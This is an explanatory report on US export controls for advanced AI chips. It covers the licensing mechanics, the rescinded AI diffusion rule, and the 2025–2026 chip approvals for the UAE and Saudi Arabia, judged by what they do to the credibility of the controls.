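# Effect of Large Gulf Chip Approvals on the Credibility of US Export Controls

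## How do US export controls on AI chips work, and what makes them credible?

US export controls on AI chips govern who outside the United States may receive the processors that train and run large AI models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules, issues the licenses and investigates violations. The controls began in October 2022 as a measure against China and later spread to countries through which chips might reach China, including the Gulf states. In 2025 and 2026 the United States nonetheless approved large sales to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, and in July 2026 it moved the UAE into its most favored group of destinations. Critics say these decisions prove that a rich enough government can bargain its way past the rules, while defenders say they reward governments that cooperate. Both claims concern credibility, meaning what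 other governments and companies believe the United States will do, and they are hard to judge without knowing how a chip gets a license.

### One shipment

Suppose an American company sells a few thousand Nvidia processors, built into servers, to a data center operator in Riyadh. The seller first classifies the goods under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover "dual-use" goods, meaning those with both civil and military uses. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the control list, and computers containing them fall under 4A090. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. A data center chip enters the strictest class at a TPP of 4,800, or at a lower score if its performance is high for its area. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per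 second, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800, well above the threshold.

Whether AI chips need a license also depends on their destination. The EAR sort countries into lettered groups. Group A:5 holds the closest partners, including Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and India, and an ordinary buyer there needs no license for AI chips. Group D:1 is a national security list that includes much of Central Asia. Group D:4 covers countries of missile-technology concern, including Saudi Arabia and, until July 2026, the UAE. Group D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. AI chips bound for any of these three D groups need a license, but countries that are also in A:5, or in a second list of partners called A:6, are exempt. The UAE is now in A:5, but most of its companies still need a license for AI chips. It is also the only A:5 member that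 belongs to none of the four international export control regimes, according to the country tables in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*.

These lists long predate AI chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can add to them. In November 2026 it extended the license requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of an unacceptable risk of diversion, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Diversion happens when a lawfully exported chip is passed to a user or country not allowed to have it.

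License requirements depend on who owns the buyer as well as where it is located. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a license for these chips wherever it operates, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Frankfurt needs one even though Germany is in A:5. The seller must also check the buyer against lists of restricted parties and ask what the chips are for. In the Riyadh case, a hidden Chinese owner would change the application.

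Exporters can sometimes skip the application by using a license exception, a standing permission to export a controlled item if certain conditions are met. The item is still controlled, so an exception is different from having no license requirement. Much of the press coverage of the July 2026 change missed this distinction, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE*. The available exceptions depend on the destination's country group. While the UAE was in D:4, for example, an exporter could not use the exception for temporary exports to show a drone subject to missile technology controls at a trade fair there, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026).

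No exception covers the Riyadh sale, so the seller applies for a license and attaches the purchase order, as the EAR text on CustomsMobile requires for AI chips. BIS shares the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the departments disagree, the dispute goes to a committee of officials, then assistant secretaries, then cabinet members and finally the president. A 1995 executive order allows 90 days for the whole process, not counting pauses. Because the president makes the final decision, a president who has promised chips to a foreign leader can deliver them without breaking any licensing rule.

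Officials start from a review policy, which tells them how far to lean before they look at the facts:

- Under a presumption of approval, BIS grants the license unless something is wrong.
- Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant makes an unusually strong case.
- Under case-by-case review, it leans neither way.

*§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, contains all three for AI chips. The presumption of denial applies to most sales to arms-embargoed countries and to companies headquartered there. It does not apply to a Saudi buyer unless its parent company is headquartered in one of those countries.

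Approval usually comes with conditions, as the published rules for China illustrate. In January 2026 BIS opened a route for sales of Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100. According to the Federal Register text, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips. The chips must also pass through an American laboratory for testing. On entering the United States they presumably incur a 25 percent tariff, which serves to raise revenue as well as protect security, as The Computer & Internet Lawyer's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains.

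After delivery, BIS can send export control officers, some of whom are stationed in the UAE, to check whether the servers are where the license put them. Commerce alone enforces the EAR and investigates violations, according to a May 2026 decision by GAO, the audit office of Congress. Willful violators face up to 20 years in prison. A visit can show where the hardware is that day, but it reveals much less about who is using it over a network. Such remote use was mostly outside the rules until November 2026, because BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

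### Why the rules reach chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them, and a server can travel from Taiwan to Riyadh without passing through the United States. The US government claims authority over such shipments through the foreign direct product rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made AI chip can fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) in either of two ways. It may be the direct product of specified US technology or software, such as chip design software, or it may come from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is itself the product of US technology.

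Every leading chip factory relies on American tools, so in practice the rule covers nearly every advanced AI chip, including those that a Chinese or European company designs and TSMC makes. The exporter of a chip that falls under the EAR must check its classification, destination and end user to determine whether it needs a license, just as a US seller would.

The rule once applied only to chips headed for listed countries or for companies based in arms-embargoed countries. It now covers all destinations, and BIS kept that scope in November 2026 when it repealed most of the January 2025 "diffusion rule", which had required licenses for AI chips everywhere, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

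The rules apply abroad, but BIS cannot inspect a warehouse in Taiwan or Malaysia at will. It depends on foreign companies to keep records and on foreign governments to allow visits and share customs data. The EAR also give allied governments a reason to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment themselves. Foreign-made tools that would otherwise need a US license for export to China do not need one if they come from a country with equivalent controls, provided the exporter has no parent company in an arms-embargoed country.

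### From China to the Gulf, 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 rules required a license to send China advanced AI chips and many of the tools for making them, with a presumption of denial for most applications. The chip threshold depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, and Nvidia soon designed versions for China with slower links and almost the same computing power. In October 2023 BIS rewrote the threshold around TPP and density, which covered those versions. It also extended the license requirement, with the presumption of denial, to Macau and all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

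The same revision extended license requirements to the Gulf. A ban on direct sales to China does little if a buyer in Dubai can order the chips and send them on, or if a Chinese company can open a subsidiary there. BIS wanted to review such orders before they shipped, so it required licenses for countries on lists it already had. One of these was D:4, which included the UAE and Saudi Arabia for reasons unrelated to AI. The choice of list still created a grievance, because a Gulf government with no record of diverting chips faced a requirement that Japan and Poland did not.

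### Two beliefs

An export control is credible if others believe the United States will apply it as stated. They must believe both the threat that those who break the terms will be refused chips and the assurance that those who meet the terms will be supplied. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat meant to change someone's conduct needs such an assurance, because a target that expects punishment whatever it does has no reason to comply. A Gulf company has little reason to remove Chinese equipment from its data centers if another company did so and still got no chips, or kept its equipment and got chips anyway.

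Schelling's earlier book, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), explains that one way to make a threat believable is to give up the freedom to back down. A negotiator who cannot offer more is in a stronger position than one who merely prefers not to. By that standard, export rules are a weak form of commitment. US law exempts them from the public notice, comment period and delay required for most federal regulations, and the July 2026 rule for the UAE took effect four days before its official publication. A presumption of denial binds the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) only until BIS changes it. President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that H200-class chips could go to China, and by January 15 *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) had replaced the presumption of denial for them with case-by-case review. Since the law constrains the government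 so little, the controls' credibility has to rest on other things, chiefly the government's record and the political damage it would suffer by reversing course.

Who is watching also matters, because the audiences want different things from the same rule.

US credibility with China depends mainly on the threat to keep refusing chips. Chinese companies and officials decide how much to spend on smuggling, rented computing power abroad and domestic chips based partly on how long they expect that refusal to last. For the top chips, the controls aim to deny China access whatever it does, so assurance has played little part, although the decision to allow H200 sales to China complicates this.

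Recipient countries such as the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and India care most about assurance that they will get chips if they meet US conditions. The US asks them to spend money now on security measures and on distancing themselves from Chinese suppliers, in return for chips later.

Allies hold parts of the chip supply chain that the United States lacks. Taiwan makes the chips, South Korea makes much of the memory, and the Netherlands and Japan make essential machines. When allied governments join a US export control, their companies give up sales to China, so those governments need to believe that American companies will not end up making those sales instead.

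Exporters, especially Nvidia, decide how closely to question a suspicious customer. A firm that expects the rules to loosen next quarter may decide its money is better spent on lobbying than on compliance.

One approval can therefore raise credibility with one audience and lower it with another. The audiences may also differ in how they respond to economic pressure. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that governments consider how a concession would affect the conflicts they expect later. In his account, an adversary resists pressure because conceding would weaken it in the next dispute, while a friendly government has less to fear and concedes more. If he is right, access to chips should win the US more concessions from Abu Dhabi than from Beijing, and a policy's success with Abu Dhabi is little evidence that it would work with Beijing.

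### Believed is not the same as effective

A credible control can still fail if companies can legally get around it. Certainty that it would never get a license gave a Chinese AI company a strong reason to rent the same chips in a Malaysian data center, which was generally lawful until November 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that chip controls assume someone can verify the end user after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted parties from renting equivalent computing power or pooling weaker chips. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

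A rule's credibility also doesn't determine how much it withholds. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) estimates the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times under the earlier rules and 3.54 times after the recent loosening. Even if BIS enforced the looser rules perfectly and everyone believed in them, they would withhold far less than the earlier ones.

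A control can also work for a while when few traders believe BIS will enforce it, either because chips are scarce or because a large AI cluster of, say, ten thousand processors needs power, cooling and technical support that a smuggler struggles to arrange.

This makes credibility hard to measure. Beliefs can't be observed directly, and conduct has several causes. A Dutch minister who declines to tighten controls on chipmaking tools may doubt Washington's resolve, or may simply be protecting the revenue of ASML, the country's largest toolmaker. Drezner argued in "The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion" (2003) that the most successful threats often leave no sanctions to study, because the target gives way first. Likewise, chip smuggling cases reach the courts, but a broker who believed the threat and turned down an order doesn't appear in any statistics.

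## What did the AI diffusion rule do, and what did its rescission leave in force?

The Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule in January 2025, a week before leaving office. The rule set in advance how many advanced AI chips most countries could import. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it four months later and promised a replacement. The Gulf deals, the licenses and the UAE's new status all came before BIS formally repealed the rule in November 2026, so judging whether they departed from the rules requires first establishing which rules applied.

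### A license for every country

Before 2025, buyers in most countries needed no license for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) changed this by requiring a license to send the most tightly controlled chips to anyone, anywhere. BIS made exceptions based on where the buyer was, how much computing power it wanted and how well it would guard the chips. In effect, the rule sorted countries into three tiers.

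The top tier consisted of 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based there could keep receiving chips without a license if they signed a certificate promising, among other things, not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train one of the most advanced models. A company whose ultimate parent was outside the top tier did not qualify, even if its data center was in a top-tier country.

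The bottom tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China. Nothing changed for them, and the presumption of denial stayed.

The middle tier covered all other countries, which put the UAE and Saudi Arabia alongside Poland, Switzerland, India and Singapore. Poland and India belong to group A:5, so ordinary buyers there had needed no license before. For Gulf buyers, who had needed one since 2023, the rule introduced a published cap and a presumption of approval below it. BIS would refuse further applications once a country reached its cap.

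### The cap in chips

BIS set the cap in total processing performance (TPP). Each middle-tier country could receive 790 million TPP under ordinary licenses from 2025 through 2027. At about 15,800 TPP for each Nvidia H100, the sum is:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

TecEx's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a guide for exporters, gives the same equivalent. Because the cap counted computing power, a country buying newer chips would have received fewer of them. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the cap would have allowed roughly 22,000 of them.

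The rule's other limits convert in the same way:

| Limit | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap, doubled after government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One national trusted operator in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same operator in 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

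Small orders, such as a few hundred chips for a university, needed no license and did not count toward the cap. The exporter had to ship to the buyer without a distributor and collect a certificate stating that the buyer was still under its annual limit.

Large buyers could also get around the country cap with a standing authorization, which BIS offered to data center operators that passed a security review. The authorization came in national and universal versions. A company from any country outside the bottom tier could apply for national status, and several companies could hold it in the same country. By 2027, each could have had more than six times the computing power that the cap allowed all ordinary licensees in that country combined.

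Universal status let companies based in the United States or the top tier build data centers almost anywhere under one authorization. They could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the United States and the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have put up to 250,000 in the middle tier, including up to 70,000 in the UAE. Those 70,000 would not have counted toward the UAE's cap.

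The diffusion rule allowed very large data centers in the Gulf if they met security requirements. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, these included FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud services, and checks on ownership, personnel and suppliers. Applicants for national status also had to disclose their business ties with governments and militaries in arms-embargoed countries, which for an Emirati or Saudi company mostly meant China.

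Under the rule, a government could also bargain for a doubled cap by giving Washington suitable assurances about protecting the chips, though BIS had discretion over whose assurances were good enough. Unlike the later Gulf deals, this offer was public and open to every middle-tier country, with a known limit on what a government could gain.

### Model weights

The rule's other new control covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Exporting unpublished weights required a license if training the model had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS would presume denial for exports to countries outside the top tier. Companies from the United States and other top-tier countries could still store their own weights in most countries if they met security conditions.

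Two exemptions kept the control on model weights narrow. It did not cover published weights, or any closed model less capable than the best open one, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. BIS argued that even one theft of a model still covered would be nearly irreversible, because anyone with the weights can copy them and send them anywhere.

### Why BIS wanted a worldwide rule

The earlier controls were based on the judgment that even a few advanced chips could help the Chinese military. The diffusion rule also reflected a concern about large clusters of chips, wherever they were located. BIS gave two main arguments for the rule, which justify different parts of it.

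The first concern was diversion. Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips, and BIS could not examine sales that needed no license. A worldwide license requirement would let it see where the chips were going and attach conditions. This is a reasonable argument for licensing, but it is weak support for a cap, because a Swiss bank's servers are no more likely to be diverted to China once Switzerland has passed 50,000 chips.

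The cap makes more sense under the second argument, about who would train the most powerful models. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep frontier training infrastructure in "the United States and closely allied countries". The bureau also expected the cap to push buyers toward trusted status and the security that came with it.

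In the short run, the cap might not have kept frontier training in the United States. Suppose a country put all 50,000 of its H100s in one cluster and ran them at 40 percent of their peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second. The cluster would perform about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and reach a total of 10²⁶ operations in roughly 58 days. But BIS expected leading developers to need far larger clusters by 2027, and it set the allowances for national trusted operators about 12 months behind what it thought the most advanced models would require.

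BIS acknowledged that restricting chip exports had a downside, since foreign companies would need large numbers of chips for the world to get the full benefit of AI, and American developers might need to build abroad to stay ahead. It included exceptions to address this, but they made the rule complicated, with three new license exceptions, two kinds of trusted operator and a table of quarterly allowances.

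### The announcement of May 13, 2025

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to start complying with the rule, but on May 13 BIS announced that it was rescinding it. BIS told enforcement staff not to apply the rule and said it would publish a formal rescission and issue a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*.

The press release said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". That fairly describes what happened to Poland and India, and middle-tier governments had objected to the downgrade. It fits the UAE and Saudi Arabia less well, because they already ranked below Japan and Germany before the rule and still did after the rescission.

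The press release announcing the rescission of the AI diffusion rule did not repeal the regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, whether the press release should have gone to Congress first, and GAO replied in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses before it takes effect, and Congress can then use a fast procedure to strike it down.

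The Commerce Department told GAO that it had only begun to rescind the diffusion rule, that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and that the press release merely told the public how it meant to use its enforcement discretion. The web version of the press release said Commerce was announcing the rescission, while the PDF said Commerce was initiating it.

GAO agreed with Commerce that Congress had nothing to review yet in the planned repeal, because it had not happened. But GAO found that the order not to enforce was itself a rule, because it set aside everyone's obligations at once, with no end date and no further step to come. Commerce had weakened its own case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", since an order with that effect would be more than an internal matter of staffing and priorities.

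On GAO's reading, the announcement could not properly take effect until Commerce submitted it to Congress, and the diffusion rule was still law a year after its supposed end. GAO cannot force an agency to act on such a decision, and the non-enforcement policy continued.

### Why the Gulf still needed licenses

Chip sales to the Gulf remained restricted after the diffusion rule ended, because BIS kept enforcing the October 2023 requirement for group D:4.

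The confusion comes partly from how BIS drafted the diffusion rule. The rule rewrote the 2023 paragraph instead of adding a separate worldwide requirement, so for the strictest class of chips a single sentence now covered Saudi Arabia, Poland and every other country. If BIS had stopped enforcing all the text the rule added, it would have dropped the requirement for the Gulf as well as for Poland. Instead, it enforced the new sentence only where the old one had applied. In spring 2026, Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) still described a license requirement that applied worldwide as written but that the administration enforced only for certain country groups.

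The same drafting also raised doubts about the requirement for Chinese-owned companies outside China, which the diffusion rule had moved into the rewritten section. Holland & Knight (2026) reported that exporters asked BIS whether the requirement still applied. BIS confirmed that it did in guidance issued on May 31, 2026, more than a year after the announcement.

The UAE's move from D:4 to A:5 in July 2026 would have ended the license requirement for the top chips in practice, since BIS was not enforcing it for A:5 members. BIS therefore made an exception for the UAE. The Federal Register text explains that the regulations specified a worldwide requirement, that BIS was enforcing it only for some destinations, and that it would keep enforcing it for the UAE, apart from the Emirati government and approved companies. For the next four months, an unapproved Emirati company needed a license for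 an H100 because of the worldwide clause of the diffusion rule, a rule the Commerce Department had called "ill-conceived and counterproductive".

BIS could not do the same for the weaker class of controlled chips, because the diffusion rule had left their license requirement tied to the D groups. BIS therefore had to name the UAE in the regulation.

### The repeal came, the replacement did not

BIS's published agenda for spring 2025 was more modest than the press release. BIS planned to rescind "portions" of the diffusion rule and write a "more streamlined framework" for deploying American AI technology abroad, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The draft rule, titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", reached the White House budget office for review on February 26, 2026. On March 13, the office announced that the draft had been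 withdrawn. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), whose author follows such filings but did not know the reason, gives no explanation.

The formal repeal came on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after the announcement, in a rule mainly about remote access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster, it removed most of the diffusion rule, including several license exceptions and the control on model weights. The new rule kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule and an exception that lets companies ship chips for manufacturing, development and storage. It replaced the worldwide license requirement with a longer version of the old country list.

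The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the new rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention the repeal.

The November rule shares one of the diffusion rule's purposes, which was to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power through third countries. But it has no equivalent of the country caps and does not specify what assurances would get a government more chips, so it would be a stretch to call it the promised replacement. It is also provisional, since BIS is taking public comments until January 19, 2027.

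### What this did to predictability

The law behind US export controls calls for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely". From May 2025 to November 2026, the rules fell well short of all three standards, though more so for some parties than for others.

Buyers in countries such as Poland and India gained access, because they went from facing a cap to facing no enforced license requirement. But they had no assurance that this would last, since the requirement was still in the regulations and BIS had promised another rule of unknown content.

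Exporters had to decide whether to follow the regulations as written or a press release. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. A seller shipping to Warsaw could reasonably assume that this administration would not prosecute, but it could be less sure about the next one.

The diffusion rule had given a Gulf buyer, such as a Saudi company, a set chip allowance, a presumption of approval below it and a published way to exceed it. After May 2025, the license requirement remained but the allowance was gone. The number of chips Saudi Arabia could get now depended on what its government could negotiate with Washington, which suited Saudi Arabia because it had a great deal to offer. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) counts this "informal rescission" among the notable events of a period in which the US government increasingly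 used export controls as a tool of foreign policy, and less purely for national security.

GAO dates the diffusion rule's effect to January 13, 2025, and only the deadline for compliance was in May. Some of the new exceptions were available at once, and BIS began counting exports toward the caps in January. The administration is therefore legally wrong to say that the rule never took effect, but it is mostly right in practice that nobody lost anything they had relied on. Few companies can have built a data center around a rule that was four months old and that a new president was likely to drop. The rule also promised little predictability, since BIS set no caps beyond 2027 and planned to review later ones every year.

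But the answer explains only the decision to drop the rule, not why the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Legal procedure doesn't explain the delay either, since BIS can change export rules without a notice and comment period.

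## What has the United States approved for the Gulf, and on what conditions?

While exporters waited for a replacement for the diffusion rule, the UAE and Saudi Arabia made their own arrangements with Washington. It is hard to tell how many chips these involve because press reports tend to add together different kinds of numbers. For example, the headline of Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026) combines about 300,000 chips that the Commerce Department has agreed to authorize for Qatar with more than 200,000 that Nvidia's partners plan to use in Israel by 2030. Neither figure includes chips already delivered. Israel needs no license for its chips because it belongs to group A:6.

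Chips are "announced" when a government or company says it plans to buy them. They are "licensed" when BIS permits a seller to export up to a set number, though the buyer may take fewer. They are "shipped" when they have left for the Gulf, and "installed" when they are running in a data center. The public record contains many announcements, a few licenses and almost nothing on shipments.

G42 is Abu Dhabi's main AI company, chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, and Humain is its state-backed Saudi counterpart. Most of the deals specify the GB300, a chip from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

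| | Announced | Licensed | Shipped | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5-gigawatt campus; a reported 500,000 chips a year, including 100,000 for G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42 (November 2025); no license needed for approved entities since July 2026 | No official total | Some American-run capacity; first 200 megawatts of G42's main cluster still "expected" in October 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years for Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain (November 2025) | No official total | Some AMD systems running by August 2026 |

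### The 2025 frameworks

President Trump toured the Gulf the same week BIS announced the end of the diffusion rule. In Abu Dhabi, he and the UAE's president unveiled the first gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus, which G42 would build with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The project rested on a new agreement between the two governments, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes the core of the campus, Stargate UAE, as a one-gigawatt cluster that will run on GB300s.

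Humain's latest plan with Nvidia includes about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts of power, or roughly 3.1 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, one gigawatt would power about 320,000 chips, and the whole Abu Dhabi campus would run about 1.6 million.

Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, at least through 2027. G42 would get 100,000 of them each year, and American companies operating in the UAE would get the rest. Three years at that pace would bring in 1.5 million chips, close to what the campus could run.

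In return, the UAE promised to match its AI spending at home with investment in AI infrastructure in the United States. BIS cited that promise fourteen months later, when it upgraded the UAE's export status.

In Saudi Arabia, company deals came before a government agreement. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund launched Humain the same week in May, and Nvidia announced that it would sell the new company several hundred thousand chips over five years, beginning with 18,000 GB300s. The two governments agreed to a memorandum called the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership in November 2025, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited the White House.

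### Six months without a license for G42 or Humain

None of this allowed Nvidia to ship anything, because both countries were still in group D:4 and every sale needed a license. Licenses came slowly. In early October 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that the UAE deal had been stuck for nearly five months, partly because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the Emirati investments settled first. Days later, Bloomberg reported that BIS had issued the first licenses under the deal, covering several billion dollars' worth of chips for data centers run by American companies but none for G42.

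Microsoft had an easier time getting licenses. It disclosed in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE under Biden-era licenses. In September, the Trump administration had licensed it to ship GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. The A100, which dates from 2020, has about an eighth of the GB300's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so the new licenses probably covered about 7,500 actual chips. Microsoft's figures therefore can't be compared directly with counts of actual chips.

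On November 19, 2025, Humain announced that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. Hours later, the U.S. Department of Commerce authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. That limit was about a third of what G42 had reportedly sought for a single year and less than 6 percent of what Humain planned to buy.

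Measured against the diffusion rule, though, the approvals were large. A GB300 performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of at least 2,500 × 16 = 40,000. Each approval therefore came to at least:

35,000 × 40,000 = 1.4 billion TPP

One company in each country thus got nearly twice the diffusion rule's three-year country cap in a single announcement. The figure may be higher, because Nvidia also sells a "GB300" module containing two of these processors, and Commerce did not specify whether it was counting processors or modules.

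The comparison makes the old rule look somewhat stricter than it was. If G42 had passed the security review for national trusted operators, its allowance would have reached 5.06 billion TPP by 2027, more than three times what it got in November 2025. Under the old rule, however, G42 would have had to meet published conditions first.

### The conditions on the November approvals

Commerce made the approvals conditional on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said BIS would monitor compliance. It did not describe the requirements, but said BIS "is engaging with the companies" about them, which suggests that officials were still working out some details when they announced the approvals.

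The clearest official description of the terms came a year later, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the department's current name for AI.) The announcement lists requirements on physical access, remote access and checks on customers' identities, and describes them as similar to those in earlier deals in the region. So G42 and Humain presumably have to control who enters the building, who logs in and who rents computing time.

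Commerce has not explained how strict these rules are. In its November 2025 statement, it also did not say whether the 35,000 chips will be delivered in stages, what the companies must report, how often BIS inspects, or what happens if a company breaks the terms. Some of this secrecy is normal. US law keeps license applications and their terms confidential unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them serves the national interest, and companies have good reasons not to publish their security arrangements.

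Secrecy still weakens credibility, because the assurance that cooperative buyers will get chips works only if other buyers can tell what counts as cooperation. Under the diffusion rule, a Malaysian data center operator could look up the security standard it had to meet. In November 2025, it could learn only that G42 had met or promised to meet some standard, without learning what that standard required.

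### The July 2026 rule, step by step

On July 10, 2026, BIS stopped reviewing individual chip sales to the UAE's biggest buyers and instead put the buyers on an approved list. The rule does this in several steps, and its Federal Register text is more complicated than most coverage of it.

BIS began by removing the UAE from group D:4 and from D:3, a similar list for chemical and biological weapons concerns. This made several license exceptions available to exporters and lifted some restrictions on Americans who support Emirati missile and drone programs. Goods controlled for missile reasons still need authorization, but exporters now have more ways to get it without applying for a license.

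BIS then added the UAE to Country Group A:5. Exporters can normally make broad use of an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) when shipping to countries in this group. The exception covers many military items, commercial satellites and sensitive industrial goods. For the UAE, however, BIS allows its use only if the final recipient and every end user appear in a new list, Supplement No. 8 to Part 740.

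For AI chips, BIS kept the license requirement for the country as a whole and exempted approved entities on the same list. The list has three parts:

- **Emirati government agencies**, including the defense ministry and armed forces, can receive AI chips without a license and can use STA. State-owned companies, government contractors and grant recipients do not qualify.
- **G42 and its subsidiary Core42** can receive AI chips without a license but cannot use STA.
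- **Eight American companies** and their subsidiaries can do both. They are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

Only the final recipient and the end users have to be on the list. A distributor in Dubai can buy servers and pass them on to Microsoft's local subsidiary without a license, but it needs one to supply them to an Emirati bank or the state oil company. Approval does not override the rules on forbidden end uses and end users, so an exporter who knows that G42's chips will serve a Chinese military program still cannot ship them freely.

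MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment company, is not on the list, but BIS stated that it "intends to favorably review" license applications involving the company. Critics of the rule have cited MGX's dealings with a Trump family crypto business. BIS's statement is not binding because it appears in the rule's explanatory text and not in the regulation itself, but in practice it comes close to a presumption of approval for MGX.

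The list sets no limit on quantity, so since July G42 can import as many chips as Nvidia will sell it. Before July, it had permission for up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would hold about 64,000 chips at 3.1 kilowatts each. Under the earlier limit, G42 would have needed either another license or chips licensed to its American partners to fill it.

The published rule may also have removed some conditions. The security and reporting requirements of November 2025 were attached to a license that G42 no longer needs for new chips, and the rule itself sets no such requirements for chips shipped without a license. The agreement between the two governments may bind G42 to equivalent terms, and chips that arrived under the earlier license presumably remain subject to its terms. But an outside reader cannot confirm from the rule alone that a GB300 delivered in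 September 2026 carries the same obligations as one delivered in March.

### The April 2027 deadline

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS issues a notice before then. According to the rule's explanatory text, the two companies will have to apply to keep their status if they have not become "U.S. companies" by that date.

BIS did not define what counts as a US company. It called the other firms "U.S.-headquartered", which at least suggests a test. For G42, being a US company might mean having a head office in the United States, being incorporated there or being owned by Americans, and these would have very different effects on who controls the chips. Registering in Delaware, for example, would change little if the same people in Abu Dhabi still made the decisions.

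The regulation contains only the expiry date. G42's approval would lapse then unless BIS acted, even if G42 had become fully American, and BIS could extend the approval even if G42 had stayed Emirati. Enforcing the condition is therefore up to BIS. An automatic expiry is still a better commitment than most export rules offer, because G42 will need licenses again unless officials act to extend its approval.

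### Joining the list in 30 days

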